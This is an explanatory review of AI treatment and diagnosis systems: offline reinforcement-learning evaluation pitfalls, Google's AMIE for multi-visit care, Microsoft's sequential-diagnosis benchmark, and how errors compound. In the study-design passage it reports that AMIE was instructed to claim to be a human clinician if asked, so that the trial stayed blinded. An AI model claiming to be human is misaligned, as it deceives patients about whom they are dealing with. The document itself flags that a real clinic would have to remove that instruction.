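*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) tested how much of an apparent benefit would remain after closer checking. It examined hospital treatment of stroke, not primary care, using a South Korean registry of 129,033 patients from 20 specialist hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 people admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, trained policies to choose among six options for preventing further clots, with or without a statin, in the acute phase and at discharge. The state contained 421 features. The study tried five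 families of algorithm and 14 rewards, though not every combination.

The standard reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The reward therefore reflected initial severity, because someone who arrives with a severe stroke will probably have a poor score at three months whatever the doctors prescribe. A separate model that used only information from before treatment explained 70% of the variation in the three-month scores. Since sicker patients also received different drugs, a difference in severity could look like an effect of treatment in the evaluation.

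Rhee then subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the actual one, so the reward measured whether the patient did better or worse than expected. The gains in the table come from fitted Q-evaluation.

| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
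| Three-month disability, adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | -0.001 to +0.008 |
| Disability and early worsening, both adjusted | +0.0025 | -0.002 to +0.007 |
| One-year disability (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| One-year disability, adjusted | -0.0004 | -0.005 to +0.004 |

One full point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the +0.0101 result (p = 0.0002) was only 6% of a point. After adjustment, it fell to 1.5% of a point, and the interval included zero. A separate analysis found that none of the treatments compared clearly reduced repeat strokes caused by clots.

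The adjustment tests the evaluation method more than it tests the drugs. The method evaluates both policies on the same patients, so subtracting a prediction made before treatment should lower both values equally. Instead, the gap between them shrank, which suggests that part of the policy's estimated benefit came from differences in severity. The comparison is imperfect because the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and very good recovery. Rhee estimates that the adjustment might also have removed up to 27% of any true benefit.

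The study can't show whether reinforcement learning would help in diabetes. Its hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve, and 98.3% of the features were essentially the same at both steps, so there was hardly a sequence to learn from. Its findings about evaluation are more likely to apply elsewhere. The effective sample size was 94 patients out of 44,894. Values taken directly from the trained policy's Q estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

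Rhee turned these checks into a six-step checklist:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the policy's own Q values if they are at least twice as large.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the benefit away.
4. Remove predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the benefit survives.
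5. Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether results hold across subgroups, and treat any difference as an idea for a trial.

The third step would have given false reassurance here. The +0.0101 result had an E-value of 18.37, which makes it look very robust, but an E-value only addresses factors missing from the data, and severity was already in the reward. Three widely cited papers that Rhee reviewed did not report the first step or any of the last three steps. The checklist comes from one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

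### When the time steps are wrong

Reinforcement learning needs a series of steps, but patients don't have tests and appointments at regular intervals. Researchers therefore often divide the record into equal periods and average the data in each one, a practice known as binning. This can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's HbA1c is 7.4% in November and 9% on 3 February, and the doctor raises the dose on 10 February. With three-month bins, the February result and the dose change fall into the same period. To avoid using information from after a decision, researchers commonly pair each period's treatment with the results from the period before, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) does. The software then learns that the doctor raised the dose at 7.4% and that HbA1c afterwards rose to 9%, when in fact the doctor raised the dose because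 of the 9% result.

Frost and colleagues measured how often binning reverses the order of events in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips. When staff changed the insulin in response to a high or low glucose reading, they usually did so within about 15 minutes. Binning reversed the order of the reading and the change in more than 70% of these pairs. It also hid some dangerously high and low readings by averaging them with normal ones.

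The researchers then trained policies on data from simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin decisions came at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Policies trained with the real timings did better than the simulated clinician that generated the data. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than that clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than those trained with the real timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the binned data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved, because the training and test data contained the same distortion.

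Random timing probably makes the simulation harsher than real care, where clinicians tend to act when a patient gets worse. But resampling is common, and 43 of the 50 studies in the review did it. Another three treated irregular visits as equal steps, which avoids averaging but still loses the length of the gaps between visits. The SingHealth model's discount doesn't account for those gaps either, because it takes 10% off a future reward for each visit, whether the next visit is in two weeks or six months.

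### Advice that a practice cannot deliver

An otherwise sound evaluation may still assume that the recommended treatment will be carried out. Singh and colleagues call the likelihood that it will be "execution intensity", and calculate it by multiplying the capacity to carry out an action by the willingness to do so.

Suppose a policy recommends a higher dose of ramipril, followed by a kidney test. The doctor agrees in 90% of cases, 80% of those patients get an appointment, 85% of those collect the tablets, and 75% of those come back for the test. This means 46% of patients receive the full plan. Another 15% take the higher dose without the test that makes it safe, so the advice could leave them worse off than no change. An average over past records may hide this risk, especially if the policy would raise doses at a small clinic that struggles to arrange blood tests.

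Clinicians can also modify a recommendation or act on it late. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore argues for evaluating the joint policy of clinician and software. Singh and colleagues found in simulations that policies that accounted for execution intensity still worked when capacity changed, and policies that ignored it did not. They have not yet shown this in real clinics.

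### The evidence ladder

Zhao's September 2026 paper arranges the evidence for a policy in six stages. Later stages depend on earlier ones but do not replace them. Zhao does not assess the SingHealth model or Duramax, but their published accounts show roughly where the evidence for each belongs.

| Rung | Question | SingHealth model | Duramax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the state, actions and reward make clinical sense? | Partly: it has guideline rules, but no action for stopping a drug | Partly: a single risk score, with penalties set by hand |
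| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Adjusted for recorded differences only | Left out rare changes and many irregular attenders |
| Estimation | Would the policy improve outcomes? | Better results where physicians happened to agree | Off-policy estimate of 93 against 68 |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Some results by starting HbA1c | Tested on patients from other parts of Hong Kong |
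| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | No | No |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | No | No |

Duramax's stress test is the stronger of the two, although its test patients used the same public health service as its training patients. An obvious test missing for the SingHealth model is to change the penalty for hypoglycaemia and see how many recommendations change. Zhao wants this kind of test to be a main result of any study. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the reward, not a best treatment.

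Zhao recommends silent deployment after testing on past records and before a full trial. The software produces advice for current patients, but nobody acts on it. A silent run would show how often the state is out of date or incomplete on the day of a visit, but not whether patients would do better with the advice.

### What defenders of the method answer

Researchers who favour reinforcement learning accept most of these problems and think many of them can be solved. Some estimators, called "doubly robust", combine importance sampling with a model of outcomes and can give the right answer if either part is correct. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) adapts standard algorithms to uneven gaps between visits and applies them to dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Such methods discount rewards by elapsed time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per week, a reward two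 weeks away keeps 98% of its value and one 26 weeks away keeps 77%. But neither kind of method can recover a reason for treatment that nobody recorded.

Singh and colleagues expect the regular measurements in chronic disease to make evaluation easier, but they accept that it is still difficult. More frequent decisions mean more ratios to multiply, so the extra data may not raise the effective sample size.

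Developers can also keep a policy close to what clinicians already do, which makes the results much more reliable. If the new policy in the earlier example raised the dose at 30% of visits instead of 80%, the effective sample size after four visits would be about 7,800 instead of 90. But *ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026), a paper on simulated Alzheimer's treatment, points out that such a policy has less room to go beyond past practice. Staying close to past practice doesn't remove confounding either. In the example of the frail patients, doctors had often used both options, so a cautious policy could still choose the wrong one.

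The strongest answer is a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), in which researchers randomise patients at more than one point in their treatment. For example, they could randomly assign 800 people with diabetes to drug A or drug B. After three months, those who had reached their target would stay on their drug, and the researchers would randomise the rest again, to add a second drug or to switch.

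The researchers now assign treatments at random, so frailty and other unrecorded factors should balance out between the groups. They also know every probability exactly, because they set it. Suppose half the patients reach the target on the first drug. The treatment of 300 people then matches the strategy "start with A, and add a second drug if needed". Of these, 200 reached the target and have a weight of 2, while 100 did not, were assigned to add a drug, and have a weight of 4. The effective sample size is about 267 out of 800, a much larger share than 90 out of 10,000.

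Researchers can randomise low-risk decisions that recur often, such as whether to send an exercise reminder, each time they arise. Zhao notes that these micro-randomised trials often measure only the immediate response, which may not lead to better health.

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) can compare only a handful of strategies, but the SingHealth model can give different advice for any combination of 49 numbers. To test a policy like that, researchers would need to randomise patients or whole practices to its advice or usual care. The results would have to include everyone assigned to the advice, even patients whose doctor ignored it and those who never collected their tablets.

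## Language-model systems that follow a patient over several visits

Unlike the SingHealth model and Duramax, a language-model system can question the patient and write a plan in ordinary words. But a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to store what matters from each visit and feed it back at the next one.

In outline, the cycle runs like this:

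1. The system talks with the patient, or reads a clinician's notes of the visit.
2. It updates a written summary of the patient.
3. It revises its list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call the differential diagnosis.
4. It writes or changes a management plan, covering tests, treatments, follow-up and what the patient should watch for.
5. When results arrive, it adds them and goes round again.

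In January, Mrs Pryce's summary might read "58, type 2 diabetes, tired for some weeks, no bleeding" and list high glucose, poor sleep and anaemia as possible causes. By April, the HbA1c of 8.1% would move high glucose to the top of that list, and the plan would change with it.

### How Google's AMIE carries a case forward

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. An earlier version handled single consultations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports that it diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors in a study of 159 acted scenarios. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) describe a version that manages illness over several visits. This version runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It uses two agents because a patient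 in a chat expects a reply within seconds and a careful plan takes longer.

The dialogue agent talks to the patient. It calls the model three times for each reply, first to decide what to do next in the conversation, then to draft a message, and finally to check the draft. The check removes questions that the patient has already answered. This spares patients from repeating themselves, but it can also leave outdated answers uncorrected. If Mrs Pryce said in January that she took no painkillers, the agent might not ask again in August. Its instructions for follow-up visits tell it to ask about changes, but a patient who thinks of ibuprofen as something for her knee may not mention it.

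The software stores a patient summary, a differential diagnosis and the current plan. The summary has ten fields, including symptoms the patient has, symptoms the patient has denied, medical history and drugs. The model rewrites the summary as the conversation goes on, with instructions to note any progression, write "N/A" where information is missing and make nothing up.

Each rewrite can lose a detail or introduce a false one. Palepu and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5 Flash had a hallucination rate above 5% on a public leaderboard, against 0.7% for its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A hallucination is a statement that the source text does not support. None of the ten fields is specifically for test results, so a rewrite could easily omit a normal result, such as Mrs Pryce's January haemoglobin, as unremarkable. AMIE does have a safeguard against this, since the model also receives the earlier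 conversations.

The differential diagnosis consists of one probable diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. The instructions allow the model to leave out the alternatives once a diagnosis is confirmed. That makes sense when a single illness explains all the patient's symptoms, but Mrs Pryce's high HbA1c would confirm poorly controlled diabetes without ruling out a second cause of her tiredness.

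### From 627 guidelines to one plan

The planning agent works from a library of 627 documents, 527 from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians. The library contains about 10.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model can take in only two million at once, so the agent has to select from the library.

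The model writes up to five search queries about the patient. A search program compares them with an abstract of each document and takes the best matches from the two collections in turn, up to a limit of 256,000 tokens. This limit fits six guidelines on average, which the model reads in full.

In a trial run on 20 practice cases, the search found just over 90% of the guidelines the case writers had listed as relevant. The model can't apply a guideline the search has missed, and a reader can't tell from the finished plan that one is missing. Patients with several conditions are most at risk of this. By December, Mrs Pryce would need guidance on diabetes, blood pressure, kidney disease, anaemia and weight loss, and all of it would have to fit within about six documents.

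While the search is running, the model drafts four plans in parallel, without the guidelines to save time. A final step then merges the drafts into one plan with access to the guidelines. Palepu and colleagues found that drafting made the plans more comprehensive, but the final step has to catch any advice in the drafts that contradicts the guidelines. A more comprehensive plan may also include tests the patient doesn't need.

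The full process takes about 80 seconds, although the developers had aimed for a minute. In the meantime, the dialogue agent continues the conversation using the previous plan. If a patient mentions chest pain, the agent's next reply may be based on a plan made before the patient mentioned it.

The model attaches citations as it writes each item of the plan. The software restricts its output to a fixed format, which is meant to stop it from citing documents outside the set it was given, but a cited document may not support the advice. Because the drafts come before the guidelines, a recommendation can start in a draft and get its citation later. In a published example about an invented patient whose headaches come from an undiagnosed adrenal tumour, 10 of the 14 items have a citation. The four without one include the advice to take a painkiller such as paracetamol and the timing of the next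 appointment.

The developers chose among designs partly by having another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare AMIE's plans with plans written by people. It rated AMIE's plans better in 75% to 95% of comparisons. Palepu and colleagues attribute this partly to language models' known bias towards machine-written text, and they used human judges for the main test.

### A hundred simulated patients

That test compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 100 invented cases. The cases were divided equally among cardiology, lung medicine, gastroenterology, neurology, and a combined group for obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. Each case ran over three visits. A trained actor played the patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and always by text chat. The script for each later visit supplied new symptoms, test results and the response to treatment.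 In many cases the patient had several illnesses or was not entirely truthful.

AMIE and the doctors could both consult the 627 guidelines, and after each visit both filled in a questionnaire with their diagnoses and plan. Ten specialist physicians rated the transcripts and plans without knowing which came from AMIE. To keep the actors from learning that they were talking to an AI, AMIE was instructed to say it was a human clinician if the question arose. Any real clinic would have to remove that instruction.

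Palepu and colleagues concluded that AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the doctors', meaning not worse by an amount that matters. Nature published the study in June 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*). The table shows the percentage of plans that specialists rated favourably in the 2025 preprint, with AMIE first and the doctors second.

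| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 88 v 74 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Treatments appropriate | No clear difference | 85 v 71 | No clear difference |
| Treatments precise enough | 94 v 67 | 90 v 70 | 91 v 70 |
| Tests precise enough | 91 v 91 | 99 v 84 | 100 v 88 |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89 v 75 | 91 v 76 | 93 v 81 |
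| No inappropriate tests | No clear difference | 79 v 83 (not significant) | 83 v 86 (not significant) |

AMIE had a clear lead over the doctors in overall quality only at the first visit. The doctors caught up at the later visits, which most resemble long-term care, once they had test results and knew the patient.

The term "non-inferior" is also stronger than the analysis supports. To show non-inferiority, researchers normally decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be, then show that it stays within that margin. The preprint states no margin. It reports tests for differences and found none in the doctors' favour, but with 100 cases a modest disadvantage could go undetected. It also gives p < 0.001 for appropriate follow-up advice in 100% of AMIE's plans and 98% of the doctors', which is wrong because a difference of two cases in 100 can't produce a p-value that small.

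AMIE's most consistent advantage over the doctors was that its plans were more precise, for example in naming a drug with its dose and frequency, which is useful to whoever has to carry out the plan. Some of the gap may come from the test, because the doctors typed their plans as free text, whereas an electronic prescribing system would have made them choose a dose.

Specialists judged that guideline references supported the treatments in 98% to 100% of AMIE's plans, compared with 86% to 88% of the doctors'. But a plan passed even if only some of its references were appropriate, so these figures do not measure how many individual citations were correct.

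Specialists and actors also scored the consultations on up to ten aspects of managing illness, such as shared decisions and adjusting the plan over time. Across those comparisons, the median result was a tie in 50% of cases, a higher score for AMIE in 42% and for the doctor in 8%.

### Medication questions

Palepu and colleagues tested drug knowledge separately, with 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from American and British drug references. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three primary care doctors in each country answered the questions first from memory and then with the relevant drug information in front of them, while AMIE had to find that information itself.

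| | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 282 easier questions, from memory | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| 282 easier questions, with drug information | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| 318 harder questions, from memory | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 318 harder questions, with drug information | 57.9% | 47.8% |

Only the differences on the harder questions were statistically clear. Even with the drug references, AMIE got about 35% of all the questions wrong. The developers had selected questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered wrongly without the drug information and correctly with it, and pharmacists then revised them. This selection made the questions harder than everyday prescribing, so the 35% is not an estimate of AMIE's prescribing error rate. The selection also probably exaggerated how much the references help AMIE.

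### What the simulation left out

The scripts fixed the patient's progress in advance, so a poor drug choice by AMIE at the first visit did not make the patient worse at the second. The study therefore tested whether AMIE could adjust a plan to new information, but could not show whether a series of its decisions leaves patients healthier.

Visits took place about two days apart, even when the scenario put weeks or months between them. Palepu and colleagues think this helped the doctors, who had less time to forget. The short gap also removed problems that commonly arise over a longer one, such as a patient missing a blood test or nobody reading a result.

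The actors communicated only in writing, so neither AMIE nor the doctors could hear breathlessness or see that a patient looked unwell. The cases had definite answers, and their mix did not represent an ordinary practice. There was little old paperwork to search, whereas a family doctor may have decades of letters. The study used British guidelines with doctors who were not British. The scores apply only to the version that Palepu and colleagues tested, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google has replaced that model with newer ones, which may make fewer errors of some kinds. The researchers say their findings do not show that AMIE is ready for clinical care. Google has since tried the system with real patients.

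### Putting a price on each test

AMIE's instructions tell it to be cautious about ordering tests, but its evaluation did not count the cost of the tests it ordered. Research on sequential diagnosis does include costs. The system starts with a few facts and chooses one question or test at a time, each with an assigned cost. After seeing each result, it decides whether to continue or commit to a diagnosis.

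Suppose two explanations for a patient's tiredness are equally likely. A $25 blood test identifies the right one 90% of the time, and a $900 scan 95% of the time. The blood test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 40 percentage points. Choosing the scan instead adds another five points but costs $875 more, which is worth paying only if a correct diagnosis is worth more than $17,500. Somebody has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth, as with the reward in a learned policy.

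*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, was carried out at Microsoft. It turned 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step exercises. One language model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or AI system asked for it. Another checked the final diagnosis against the published one. Each round of questions cost $300, the price of a visit, and tests cost what a large American health system charged in 2023.

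The published cases did not include results for every test that someone might order. At first, the model that held the case file returned "Not Available" for missing results, but this revealed that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. The researchers then had the model make up a plausible result that fitted the case. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, both real and made-up. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

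Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, uses one language model to play all five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In the table, MAI-DxO runs on OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed.

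| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most informative comparison is between o3 alone and MAI-DxO with a budget, because both use the same underlying model. MAI-DxO was as accurate as o3 alone and cut the cost by more than two-thirds. In one case, the patient had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital. o3 alone investigated a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

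The comparison with physicians is much less fair. The physicians could not use a search engine, a textbook or a colleague, because the answers were online. They worked on the 56 newest cases, while the figures for AI cover all 304. However, the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. All the physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist.

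The cases are very unlike those in primary care. Editors chose them because they were hard and instructive, and no patient was healthy or had a minor illness that would pass. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. Where serious disease is rare, a system that always looks for a diagnosis could order many unnecessary tests. The exercise also has no option to wait two weeks and look again. Results arrive at once, the patient never declines a test, and the case ends with the diagnosis, before any treatment. The finding that a cheap question, asked early, can replace an expensive test may still apply to primary care.

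Two studies from 2026 use other cases but do not fill this gap, and neither was done in live primary care. In tests on exam questions and hospital records, *GraphDx* (2026) found that adding a structured map of diseases, findings and costs to three language models raised diagnostic success from 50–68% to 79–93% and cut test costs by 20–54%. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA, an agent that works inside electronic health records, diagnosed nearly 88% of cases correctly, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians.

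### Compared with learned treatment policies

A learned policy maximises a written reward that anyone can inspect and dispute, but AMIE has no such formula for a patient's health. Google trained it on medical conversations and then on judgements by people and models about which of two answers was better, so its training favoured replies and plans that raters liked. Its medical priorities come from the guidelines and from pages of written instructions. Nobody fitted its plans to the outcomes in treatment records, so confounding by indication does not distort them the way it can distort a learned policy. For the same reason, AMIE does not produce its own estimate of what a drug will do for Mrs Pryce over ten years.

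Some systems combine the two types. *CDPR* (2026) describes a language model that chooses one examination at a time and is rewarded in training for a correct final diagnosis.

The systems' explanations differ in a similar way. A doctor can see that the SingHealth model scored one drug above another, and can see from its guideline rules why it excluded a third, but the model can't produce a written explanation of why the first drug scored well. AMIE gives reasons and sources that a doctor can read and check, but the reasons are also generated text and may not be what produced the recommendation. AMIE's drafts also vary by design between runs, so the same patient could receive two different plans, each with a sensible explanation. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) makes a related criticism of Microsoft's approach, that a system's choices are harder to audit when it can request any test in its own words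 than when it chooses from a fixed list.

The clearest practical difference between the systems is how they handle missing information. The SingHealth model fills a gap with an older or typical value and treats it as a current measurement. A language-model system can leave the gap visible and ask about it. In August, it could find out about the ibuprofen with one question, but a policy that has no action for asking questions could not.

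Evaluations on old records give a system little practice at asking new questions, because the records contain only the answers to questions that were already asked. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses records from 1,834 emergency department patients with abdominal pain to examine when a diagnostic system can safely stop testing. If the system requests a test that isn't in the record, it is told that there is no recorded result, and the test still counts against it. This avoids inventing data, but it penalizes the system for requesting a test that the original doctors did not order, even though the request might have been right.

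## How one error spreads to later decisions

Small error rates add up over a long series of decisions. If software gets each decision right 98% of the time, and an error in one decision does not affect the next, it will get ten decisions in a row right for 82% of patients (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95% per decision, the figure falls to 60%. These accuracy rates are invented for illustration, and decisions about one patient are rarely independent.

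The calculation can be too pessimistic because errors tend to cluster among difficult patients. Suppose the software never errs with 90% of patients but gets one decision in five wrong with the other 10%. It is still right in 98% of decisions overall, and 91% of patients now get through ten decisions without an error. The difficult patients average two errors each, and nearly nine in ten of them have at least one.

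A calculation that treats errors as independent can be too optimistic, because one error may cause others. Suppose the error rate is 2% until the first error and 30% at every decision after it. The share of patients with ten correct decisions is still 82%, but there are 44 errors per 100 patients, compared with 20 if the rate had stayed at 2%. A study that reported only the share of patients with no errors would not show this increase.

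### Getting back on course

Later decisions can also correct earlier ones. Let e be the chance that a patient whose care is on course goes off course at the next step, and r the chance that someone puts an off-course case right at the next step. Over many steps, the number of patients going off course comes to equal the number returning. If p is the share off course, then

(1 - p) × e = p × r, so p = e / (e + r)

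| Chance of going off course (e) | Chance of recovery (r) | Long-run share off course | Average time off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% | 4 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 20 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 10 steps |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 33% | 20 steps |

The first two rows have the same error rate, but the share of patients off course is three times as high in the second. With a visit every three months, an error would last a year on average in the first row and five years in the second. Starting from the second row, doubling the recovery rate reduces the share off course as much as halving the error rate does, but doubling the recovery rate also halves the average time an error lasts.

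Recovery depends on someone noticing the error. A practice that acts on every problem it finds, but finds only one in twenty at each visit, has an r of 0.05. Such a practice might benefit more from a reliable way to spot missed blood tests than from a more accurate model.

A short study could easily miss the effect of a lower recovery rate. If every patient starts on course, 13% are off course after four steps with the higher recovery rate and 17% with the lower one, but these shares eventually reach 17% and 50%. The 11 primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed lasted from about one to twelve months.

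The formula also treats recovery from an error as complete, but it may be only partial. If a doctor leaves out a blood count in January, a colleague can order it in December, but a cancer may have grown in the meantime.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's choices from examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's total error can grow with the square of the number of decisions. This happens because a mistake can put the program in a situation the expert never got into, for which it has no training example. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its training examples.

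Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the program's expected total cost over T decisions, J(π*) is the expert's, and ε is how often the program departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert encountered. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. With ε at 2%, the program would then make about 1.0 mistakes over 10 decisions and 3.7 over 20, so doubling the number of decisions multiplies the expected mistakes by about 3.6. If errors were independent, the total would only double, from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula's upper limits for 10 and 20 decisions are 2 and 8.

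The result assumes that the penalty for any single decision is at most 1 and that the program makes every decision without an expert stepping in. It gives an upper limit on the extra penalty, although Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems this penalty does grow with the square of the length of the sequence.

The extra loss grows only in proportion to the number of decisions, T, if an expert who took over after any mistake could limit the extra loss from that mistake to u. The total is then at most uTε, where ε is now the program's error rate in the situations that its own decisions produce. With u at 2, ε at 2% and 20 decisions, the upper limit is 0.8 instead of 8.

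To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues let the program act, asked the expert what to do in each situation it reached, added the answers to the training data and retrained the program. This worked in a car-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Medical developers could do the same with simulated patients.

The theorem does not apply directly to the SingHealth model or Duramax, since both maximise a reward rather than simply copying clinicians. But they face a similar problem. If the software's advice has put a patient on an unusual combination of drugs, the records may contain few comparable patients.

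Copying also has limits when the program and the expert observe different things. A doctor may, for example, act on a patient's breathlessness in the waiting room and never write it down. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a program in this position must make some mistakes however much expert data it has, and argue that it needs to interact with its environment.

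### Why errors stay in the record

Some errors last because people and software copy them. If Mrs Pryce says in January that she takes no painkillers, her answer may reappear in the April and August notes. A reader in August sees three entries that agree, although Mrs Pryce answered only once, before she started taking ibuprofen. Palepu and colleagues gave AMIE's dialogue and planning agents access to the same stored summary, so a false entry could affect both the questions AMIE asked and the plan it made. Storing the date and source of each fact would at least show how old it was.

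An early diagnosis can also limit what anyone asks next, an effect doctors call anchoring. Once someone records high glucose as the cause of Mrs Pryce's tiredness, a doctor or program may ask about her diet and whether she takes her tablets, but not about bleeding or changes in her bowels. Her answers will seem to confirm the diagnosis because none of the questions could have pointed to a different one. Writing down the main alternative, and the result that would favour it, gives the next clinician a reason to ask about it.

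When a doctor does not order a test, no result can contradict the diagnosis. Software that fills in missing data with typical values, as the SingHealth model does, can also hide the omission.

Follow-up can fail even when everyone believes they have done their part. If the doctor who ordered Mrs Pryce's two-week kidney test goes on leave, the result may sit unread in the doctor's inbox while Mrs Pryce takes the silence as good news. Software may make this worse if staff assume it is tracking the result but nobody has set it up to do so.

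All of these problems lower r, the chance of recovery, and may leave e unchanged. A test of single decisions would therefore not detect them.

### From swollen ankles to gout

A prescribing cascade starts when someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it. Amlodipine, which Mrs Pryce takes for blood pressure, often makes the ankles swell, especially at higher doses. It widens small arteries, which pushes fluid into the tissues. A diuretic, which makes the body pass more salt and water, does little for this kind of swelling.

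In this alternative version of her year, the first doctor doubles her amlodipine in January instead of starting ramipril.

| Visit | What happens | How someone could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| January | The doctor raises amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg | Warn her that her ankles may swell and ask her to report it |
| April | Both ankles are swollen; the nurse practitioner records "fluid retention" and adds indapamide, a diuretic | Ask when the swelling began; check for heart, liver and kidney disease; try less amlodipine |
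| August | Her potassium is low and her knee is sore; the second doctor adds potassium tablets, and she buys ibuprofen | Ask why she takes indapamide and whether the swelling has gone; ask what she takes for the knee |
| December | The knee pain turns out to be gout; the first doctor adds allopurinol to prevent further attacks | List her drugs in the order she started them, and ask which ones treat the effects of another |

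Diuretics can lower potassium and raise uric acid, the substance that causes gout. By December, Mrs Pryce has three extra prescriptions, none of which she would have needed if someone had recognised the cause of the swelling. She is also taking ibuprofen, which is more likely to harm the kidneys when taken with a diuretic.

The April decision is the easiest to defend. Swollen ankles can be a sign of heart failure or kidney disease, and she has raised albumin in her urine, so blaming the amlodipine without checking would also be a mistake. Indapamide also lowers blood pressure, so her next reading improves and the prescription looks like a success. If a policy were rewarded for reaching a blood pressure target, the prescription would be scored as a success too.

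By August, the record lists "fluid retention" as a diagnosis, and the second doctor has no obvious reason to question it. Each new drug is a standard treatment for the problem seen at that visit, so a reviewer who looked at one visit at a time might approve them all. An audit of the whole trajectory, like the one by Chen and colleagues, is more likely to find the error.

Reversing the cascade means stopping drugs. The SingHealth glucose model has no action for that, and a blood pressure policy built the same way could only add drugs or change doses. A language-model system could suggest reducing the amlodipine if its summary still showed when the dose went up and when the swelling started.

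### Language models in long conversations

Experiments with language models show a similar build-up of errors within a single conversation, though mostly outside medicine. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. The models received each task either all at once or one detail at a time, with another language model playing the user. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the details came one at a time.

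Models given the same details as a single list kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the details was not the main cause. The conversation also ended as soon as a model answered correctly, so the models often had several attempts.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the best and worst results. The best results fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

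Repeating earlier details helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% when it had all the details at once and 59% when they came one by one. The score rose to 65% when the simulated user repeated all the earlier details in every message, and to 77% when the user repeated them once at the end. Repeating them once at the end is hard to do in a real consultation, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. AMIE's running summary serves a similar purpose to repeating the details.

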